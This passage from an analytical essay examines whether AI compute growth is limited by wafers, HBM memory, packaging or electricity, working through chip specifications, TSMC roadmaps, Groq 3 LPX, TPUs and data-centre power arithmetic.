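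Nvidia's own 4-bit format has a similar purpose. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, and Nvidia claims that accuracy is often within about 1% of what 8-bit numbers achieve. The format also reduces the memory a model needs by a factor of about 1.8. Lower precision therefore saves both silicon and HBM, and progress on both will slow when precision can't be lowered any further.

A chip designer can also speed up the most useful number format at the expense of others. The B300 has as many transistors as the B200 and uses the same process, but it does 50% more 4-bit operations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the B300 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use, and that its speed with 8-bit whole numbers fell from 4,500 trillion to 300 trillion operations per second. Anyone whose models work at 4 bits therefore gets more computing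 from the same wafers.

Some of Dally's efficiency gains would use more silicon. His 2023 talk describes a small experimental chip that does 96 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure, partly because it uses 4-bit numbers. It reaches this efficiency at its lowest voltage, where it runs slowly. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. Running it at the slowest setting is a poor choice when wafers are scarce, because the same work would take almost 12 times as much silicon as at the fastest.

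### Larger packages and the same wafers

Suppose a wafer yields 60 working dies and each does 1 unit of work. A designer can sell them as 60 single-die chips or as 30 chips with two dies each. Each two-die chip is twice as powerful, but the wafer provides 60 units of work either way.

Larger packages also let dies exchange data faster. The two dies in a B300 exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, compared with 1.8 terabytes per second between separate chips in a rack. This helps when a model is too large for one die, but it doesn't increase the supply of dies.

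TSMC plans packages that could hold 24 chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip) and 24 stacks of HBM by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. TSMC says such a package would contain 48 times as many computing transistors as a 2024 package with two 7 nm chiplets. It would have 12 times as many chiplets, each with four times as many transistors. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from using more silicon.

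Progress will probably be smaller than even the fourfold gain in density, because the best AI chips of 2024 already used a newer process than 7 nm. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit only 20% more transistors into the same area than its 2 nm process, and A13, due a year later, will add another 6%. Tom's Hardware also points out that stacked dies can overheat, so designers often use the lower die for memory instead of arithmetic. It expects the largest packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s.

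The roadmap is more encouraging for memory. TSMC expects the 2029 package to have 34 times the memory bandwidth of a 2024 package with eight HBM stacks. It would have three times as many stacks, so each stack would be about 11 times as fast. TSMC attributes this to more connections per stack and better logic dies under the memory. If memory makers and TSMC achieve this speed, each stack could support much more text generation.

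### What smaller transistors still offer

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares manufacturing processes by cost and density. Its estimates are relative to 12 nm:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area per transistor | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

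The figures are rough, since the rows are slightly inconsistent (the wafer price and area for 3 nm imply a cost of 0.37 per transistor). They contradict the *Asterisk* essay's claim that the price per transistor stopped falling in 2011, because the cost here halves between 12 nm and 5 nm. However, it barely falls from 5 nm to 3 nm.

Moving from 5 nm to 3 nm therefore does little for a buyer who is short of money. It helps more when the industry is short of wafers, because each 3 nm wafer holds about 57% more transistors, but 3 nm wafers are themselves scarce.

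Nvidia's Rubin, its first 3 nm AI chip, fits these estimates. Nvidia says it does 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the B300. It also has two dies per package, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. If the dies are about the same size as the B300's, the higher transistor density alone could explain the 16-bit gain. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at 8-bit operations, so Nvidia must also have devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

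Extra transistors speed up a language model less than they speed up arithmetic. *Defying Moore* estimates the effect by dividing a model's running time into the shares spent on arithmetic, on memory and on other delays:

*speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speedup + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup)*

For language models, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the running time, memory 26% and delays 10%. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast, but the article holds memory bandwidth constant to isolate the effect of the transistors. The memory portion therefore takes as long as before, and the whole model runs at most 2.9 times as fast. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes it 1.45 times as fast.

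The method predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run BERT, an older language model, 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. Generating text with today's models probably benefits even less from smaller transistors, because it spends more of its time accessing memory than BERT does.

*Defying Moore* also argues that designers could avoid the newest processes. In its modelling, a specialised 12 nm chip outperforms both the A100 and the H100. Using such chips could relieve the shortage of advanced wafers, but they would still work best with HBM, and each 12 nm transistor uses more than twice as much power as a 5 nm one.

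### Computation per gigabyte of HBM

Dividing a chip's specified operation rate by its memory capacity shows whether designers are getting more computation from each gigabyte. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory, or about 25 trillion operations per second per gigabyte. The table gives the same ratio for newer chips, using operation rates from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and from Nvidia.

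| Chip | HBM | 16-bit operations per GB | 8-bit operations per GB | Operations per GB at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12 trillion | 25 trillion | 25 trillion (8-bit) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7 trillion | 14 trillion | 14 trillion (8-bit) |
| B200 | 192 GB | 13 trillion | 26 trillion | 52 trillion (4-bit) |
| B300 | 288 GB | 9 trillion | 17 trillion | 52 trillion (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 14 trillion | 61 trillion | 122 trillion (4-bit) |

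At 8 bits, the B300 has about 40% more memory per unit of computation than the H100. If the buyer also switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, the B300 has about half as much per unit as the H100 does at 8 bits. Rubin has less memory per unit of computation than the B300, because Nvidia kept the memory at 288 gigabytes and made the chip much faster.

Between the H100's release in 2022 and Rubin's in 2026, 8-bit operations per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew about 25% a year, while 16-bit operations per gigabyte grew only 3% a year. If HBM output grew 45% a year, as one forecast suggested, and 8-bit operations per gigabyte kept growing 25%, the compute added each year would grow by a factor of about 1.8 annually. Sales of AI compute have been growing faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

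Even 1.8 may be too high, because the HBM4 in Rubin could take up to a third more wafer capacity per gigabyte than earlier HBM. If it takes the full third more, Rubin's 8-bit gain over the B300 would be about 2.6 times per memory wafer, instead of 3.5.

### Why designers added memory

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* says the extra memory matters most for long conversations. Nvidia similarly says the B300's memory lets one chip hold a larger model and longer contexts and serve more users at once.

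Putting more memory in each chip can reduce the total memory needed. Suppose a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes and each user's conversation needs another gigabyte. An H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations and can serve 10 users at once, while an H200 has 71 and can serve 71. To generate one token for every user, a chip reads its whole memory once, which takes the H100 about 24 milliseconds and the H200 about 29. The H100 therefore generates about 420 tokens a second and the H200 about 2,400, more than three times as many per gigabyte of memory.

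The result changes when several chips share one copy of the model. Eight H100s have 570 gigabytes left for conversations, and eight H200s have 1,058. If we ignore the time the chips spend exchanging results, the H200s generate about 50% more text but have 76% more total memory, so the H100s now generate more text per gigabyte.

The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but the same memory bandwidth, so on this estimate, a rack of 72 B300s sharing a 500-gigabyte model would generate only about 1% more text than a rack of 72 B200s. The extra memory is still useful for keeping conversations ready between requests, which matters for agents that pause to use other software. But in a shortage, the same HBM might produce more text in additional B200s, if there were enough logic dies and packaging to make them.

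Nvidia has little reason to use less memory for the industry's sake. If it can get the memory, putting more in each chip makes the chip easier to sell, even if rivals then have to make fewer chips.

### Chips that don't need HBM

Nvidia now also sells a chip with no HBM. In December 2025 it paid a reported $20 billion to license technology from the start-up Groq, and the resulting system, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by August 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. Samsung makes the chips on its 4 nm process, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*. The chips therefore don't compete for TSMC's wafers or for HBM.

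Groq's chips save HBM by using far more logic silicon. Each chip keeps its data in 500 megabytes of built-in SRAM. By Nvidia's figures, it reads this memory at 150 terabytes per second, almost eight times as fast as a Rubin reads its HBM. But the 256 chips in a rack hold only 128 gigabytes in total, less than half as much as one Rubin. A model that fills 500 gigabytes would fit on two Rubins but would need 1,000 Groq chips.

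Nvidia reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second when the system ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, with a context of 100,000 tokens. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the parameters take up 31 gigabytes, so by Erdil's formula a single Rubin could generate at most about 620 tokens per second for one user. The comparison favors Groq, because holding the same parameters would take at least 62 of its chips. The test also used a much smaller model than those for which Davies and colleagues calculated a limit of 1,000 tokens per second on HBM3. The measured speed doesn't show how much text the system produces per chip or per dollar.

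Nvidia sells the Groq racks as an addition to Rubin. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes two ways to divide the work. Rubin can process the user's request and the Groq chips generate the answer, or Rubin can hold the context in its HBM while the Groq chips do part of the calculation for each token. Either way, the buyer still needs HBM, though each gigabyte may support more output. Nvidia projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models.

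Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many Groq chips it will make. In *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, Kwon (2026) names the cloud company Nebius as the first customer but says the size of its order and the delivery schedule are secret. Kwon also notes that the chips are poorly suited to training. AMD is working with Cerebras, which also makes chips for fast responses.

Industry sources cited in DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'nın AI planları büyüyor* expect the next Groq chips to use stacked DRAM, the kind of memory manufacturers also use to build HBM, because SRAM holds too little for growing models. The chips would then depend on the memory industry again.

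Better software could also reduce the need for such chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, a program that makes ordinary GPUs generate text faster. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it in their high-speed services.

Nvidia also planned a chip with cheaper memory, the Rubin CPX, which was to have 128 gigabytes of the GDDR7 used in graphics cards. It would have suited long requests, which need arithmetic more than bandwidth. But 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* reports that Groq's chip displaced one of Nvidia's own designs. The displaced design was probably the CPX, since Nvidia's current list of Rubin racks doesn't include it.

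### Custom chips and other packaging companies

Google's TPUs are the most successful alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google ships the second-largest number of AI chips, mostly to its own data centres. But the newer TPUs need the same scarce 3 nm wafers, and Epoch AI finds that the TPU v7, like Nvidia's chips, uses more HBM.

Whether Google's TPU v7 or Nvidia's Rubin gets more computing out of a wafer depends on the numerical precision. SemiAnalysis estimates that the silicon for one Rubin could make slightly more than two TPU v7s. At 8 bits, the Rubin would do about 1.8 times as much work as those TPUs. At 16 bits, the TPUs would do about 20% more than the Rubin if they run at half their 8-bit speed, as most chips do. A company that uses custom chips therefore saves mainly by not paying Nvidia's margin, which helps if it is short of money.

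Using other packaging companies directly relieves the packaging shortage. Taiwanese firms such as ASE, SPIL and Powertech have begun to take orders that TSMC can't fill, according to DonanımHaber. Analysts estimate that in 2028 Intel could add packaging capacity equal to 15% to 30% of TSMC's. The extra packages would still need logic dies and HBM.

### How long a new design takes

*Defying Moore* puts the typical time from the first design code to a working chip at about 18 months. Mass production takes longer. Samsung had started making the Groq 3 chips by March 2026, and full production followed about five months later. Nvidia could launch the product within a year of the licensing deal only because Groq had already done most of the design work.

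On that timetable, if engineers started writing a chip's design code in January 2027, the chip would work by mid-2028 and reach full production around the end of that year. A new chip designed in response to the 2026 memory shortage would therefore arrive in time only if the shortage lasted at least two more years.

AI could shorten the design stage by writing and checking parts of the design. Engineers have already automated some of this work. For example, Nvidia's researchers made their experimental 4-bit chip with MAGNet, a program that generates circuits from a higher-level description. If AI halved the 18 months, the chip begun in January 2027 could reach full production in early 2028. That may be optimistic, because the 18 months include the time a factory needs to make the first samples. Faster design would let chipmakers adapt sooner to a shortage of memory or a change in AI models,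 but they would still have to wait for the same wafers, memory and packaging to make each new chip.

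## When electricity is the limit

When a site's power supply is fixed, its compute equals the available watts times performance per watt. Once all the power is in use, only more power-efficient chips can increase compute. These may not be the chips that make the best use of scarce wafers or memory.

*The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that useful computation per watt will drive the next decade of progress more than smaller transistors alone. The paper counts the efficiency of the whole system, including memory, networks and software, and calls Watt's Law a rule of thumb.

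### Two chip generations at a one-gigawatt site

AI chips use less than half of the power in a typical AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates the rest mainly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. At full load, the other parts of the server multiply the chips' power use by 1.53. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply it by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4:

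*1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44*

A one-gigawatt site has about 410 megawatts for its AI chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the GPU in a GB200 at 1,200 watts. The newer chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100.

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 0.70 kW | 1.20 kW |
| Power per chip, with servers, network and cooling | 1.71 kW | 2.93 kW |
| Chips that one gigawatt can run | 585,000 | 342,000 |
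| Compute in H100-equivalents | 585,000 | 854,000 |

The site can hold 42% fewer GB200s than H100s but gets 46% more compute from them. Matching that with H100s would take about 1.46 gigawatts. Even if H100s were free, filling the site with them would give the operator less compute than buying GB200s. The H100 figures are less certain, because Epoch AI's multipliers describe GB200 systems.

S&P Global gives an example with a much larger gain, in which 2,000 Blackwell chips using 4 megawatts can replace 8,000 chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, using 15 megawatts. At that rate, one gigawatt of Blackwell chips would do 3.75 times as much work as one gigawatt of Hopper chips. Each Blackwell does the work of four Hoppers in this example instead of 2.5, perhaps because of better software and faster links between chips.

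But the two power figures may not be comparable. The Blackwell figure comes to 2 kilowatts per chip, close to what Epoch AI's multipliers give for a GB200 excluding cooling. The Hopper figure comes to 1.9 kilowatts per chip, more than the multipliers give for an H100 even with cooling included. The example is probably Nvidia's own, so 46% is a safer estimate of the gain in peak performance, though some training jobs may gain more.

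A chip's speed alone can be misleading when power is scarce. According to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says its Trainium4 chip will do ten times as many 4-bit operations per second as Trainium3 and be twice as power-efficient. If both figures refer to the same operations, each new chip will draw five times as much power. A site already using all its available power would then only double its compute by switching from Trainium3 to Trainium4.

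Operators can also get more computing from a site by reducing its power overhead. If cooling and losses multiplied power use by 1.2 instead of 1.4, the site could run 17% more chips of either generation. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, AWS says that better power planning and fuller use of its servers have increased the useful work of its data centres by the equivalent of 750 megawatts a year. If so, AWS gains that capacity without a new power connection.

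### Why more spending requires more electricity

The work that leading chips do per watt may be growing by about 30% a year. Epoch AI puts the growth at roughly 40% a year, but it also says that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Efficiency tripled from Nvidia's A100 in 2020 to its B200 in 2024, or 32% a year.

Chips have also become better value for money, which offsets the effect of efficiency on total power use:

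*watts per dollar = performance per dollar ÷ performance per watt*

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at about the same rate, so the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much additional power. Power per dollar may have risen recently. At its 2025 price, an H100 draws about 27 watts per $1,000, and a GB200 draws about 32.

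$1 billion of GB200s needs about 79 megawatts, including power for servers, networks and cooling. At that rate, the roughly $196 billion of AI chips bought in 2025 would need about 15 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so the chips bought in 2025 account for about half of that demand.

Cheaper chips would make a power shortage worse. If Nvidia halved its prices and buyers spent the same amount, they would get twice as many chips and need twice as much electricity to run them.

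Sales of AI compute are growing 2.5-fold a year and work per watt is improving by 30% to 40% a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9.

The largest cloud companies plan to expand more slowly than that. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was on track to roughly double its overall capacity in two years. Amazon plans to double its power capacity by the end of 2027 (Chen, 2026). Doubling in two years means growing 41% a year. If the average chip in these data centres also became 40% more efficient each year, their compute would roughly double annually. AI compute could grow faster if the companies moved power to it from ordinary cloud services.

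### Whether chips are waiting for power

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that a company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". According to Tom's Hardware, he said this was his problem at the time, not the supply of chips. He lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other services ready for computing equipment.

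Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said much the same on the company's October earnings call. She said that for the past few years Microsoft had been short of "the space or the power" to install processors, not of the processors themselves.

These statements are good evidence that Microsoft was short of powered buildings in 2025, because a company gains little by admitting that it can't use what it has bought. But neither executive said how many chips were idle. Nadella also described the problem as finishing buildings near power quickly enough, so his remark doesn't show that the country had too few power plants.

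A fast-growing company will always have some idle chips, because new ones take time to install. If the total number of chips it has received grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and each chip takes two months to install, about 14% of that total won't be running at any moment, even with plenty of power. If installation takes one month, the share falls to about 7%. Microsoft says it nearly halved the time from delivery to operation for new GPUs in its largest regions over the year to June 2026. Idle chips would be evidence of a power shortage only if their share were well above what installation time explains.

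By mid-2026, Microsoft was describing a more general shortage. It added a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter to June, and Hood said customers quickly took the extra capacity that became available early. She said demand still exceeded supply but didn't say whether chips or power were scarcer. In October, she again said that demand exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

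Microsoft spent less than planned that quarter because of late deliveries from companies that rent out GPUs, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Those companies could have been waiting for chips, loans, construction or power, so the shortfall doesn't show which of these was the limit.

Processors and other short-lived equipment made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in that quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. This suggests that Microsoft now has more buildings with power for chips, since it would have little reason to buy so many otherwise. But part of the increase may come from a change in accounting. From July, Microsoft classified more of its data-centre leases in a way that excludes them from capital expenditure, which raises the share of everything else.

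Amazon's statements suggest that few of its chips are idle. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company installed an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost immediately, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. That comes to more than two million chips a year. AWS plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If each used as much power as a GB200, they would need nearly 6 gigawatts, so AWS must expect to have much more power soon.

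Even so, a cloud company can be short of power without having many idle chips. In an interview reported in 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), Jassy said that Amazon commits money to buildings about two years ahead but orders servers and network equipment only a few months ahead. If a building is late, Amazon can postpone the chips, and the shortage would then show up as weaker orders at Nvidia and TSMC.

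In late 2026, both companies still reported more demand than they could meet, and TSMC's estimate already allows for construction delays and limits on electricity. If electricity were limiting the whole market, chipmakers should have started to find it harder to sell their chips.

The use of old chips also suggests that new ones are scarce. An operator short of power but able to buy plenty of new chips should replace its A100s with B200s, which would triple the compute from the same electricity. But A100 rental prices rose during 2026. Some owners may keep old chips because their buildings can't cool newer racks, but widespread demand for A100s is hard to explain if better chips are easy to get.

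*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in July Amazon added $20 billion to its planned 2026 spending because of higher prices for memory and other components. This also suggests that cloud companies expect to use the equipment, since they would otherwise be less willing to pay such prices.

### Paying for power sooner

High rents give operators a strong reason to build their own power plants instead of waiting for the grid. At the B200 rents of late November 2026, the 342,000 chips in the one-gigawatt example would earn about $28 billion a year. Running the site at full power would cost about $0.9 billion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tripling the price of electricity would add about $1.8 billion a year, or 6% of the rent, so the operator would gain far more by opening a year earlier than it would lose by paying the higher price.

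Those rents would probably fall if many large sites opened at once, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even after a large drop. On-site power still depends on getting generators, fuel and permits. If an operator can get them, a power shortage mainly raises its costs, but otherwise spending more won't bring the site into use sooner.

Companies can also shorten construction. AWS says it now takes 12 months to go from signing a lease to having a site ready, down from about 30. It divides projects into smaller units that crews can build at the same time, and about half of the electrical and mechanical work is now done in factories. These figures exclude the time AWS spends looking for a site with enough power before it signs a lease.

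Splitting a training run among several sites could reduce the need for one very large grid connection. Pilz and colleagues suggest this because their trend implies that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The developer would still need the same total power but could draw it in smaller amounts where the grid has spare capacity. However, the sites would have to exchange data over longer distances, which could slow the training.

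### How both limits can apply at once

Chips and power can both be scarce at the same time because companies have them in different proportions. Suppose one company has 80 chips and enough power to run 100, while another has 100 chips and enough power to run 80. Each can run only 80 chips, so the first would benefit from more chips and the second from more power. Together they have 180 chips and enough power to run them all, but only 160 are running.

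If the second company moved 20 chips to the first company's site, all 180 could run without anyone making more chips or adding power supply. Companies do something similar when they rent computing capacity. In late 2025, for example, Microsoft signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion to rent capacity from the cloud company Nebius. Renting can let one company serve its customers using another's power supply, but contracts take time to negotiate, and some buildings can't cool the newest chips.

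Shortages of other inputs can add to the mismatch. In April 2026, data-centre companies were short of memory, fibre-optic cable, electric power and undeveloped land, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. A company may have land and power but still be waiting for cable, or have all its equipment but no electricity connection.
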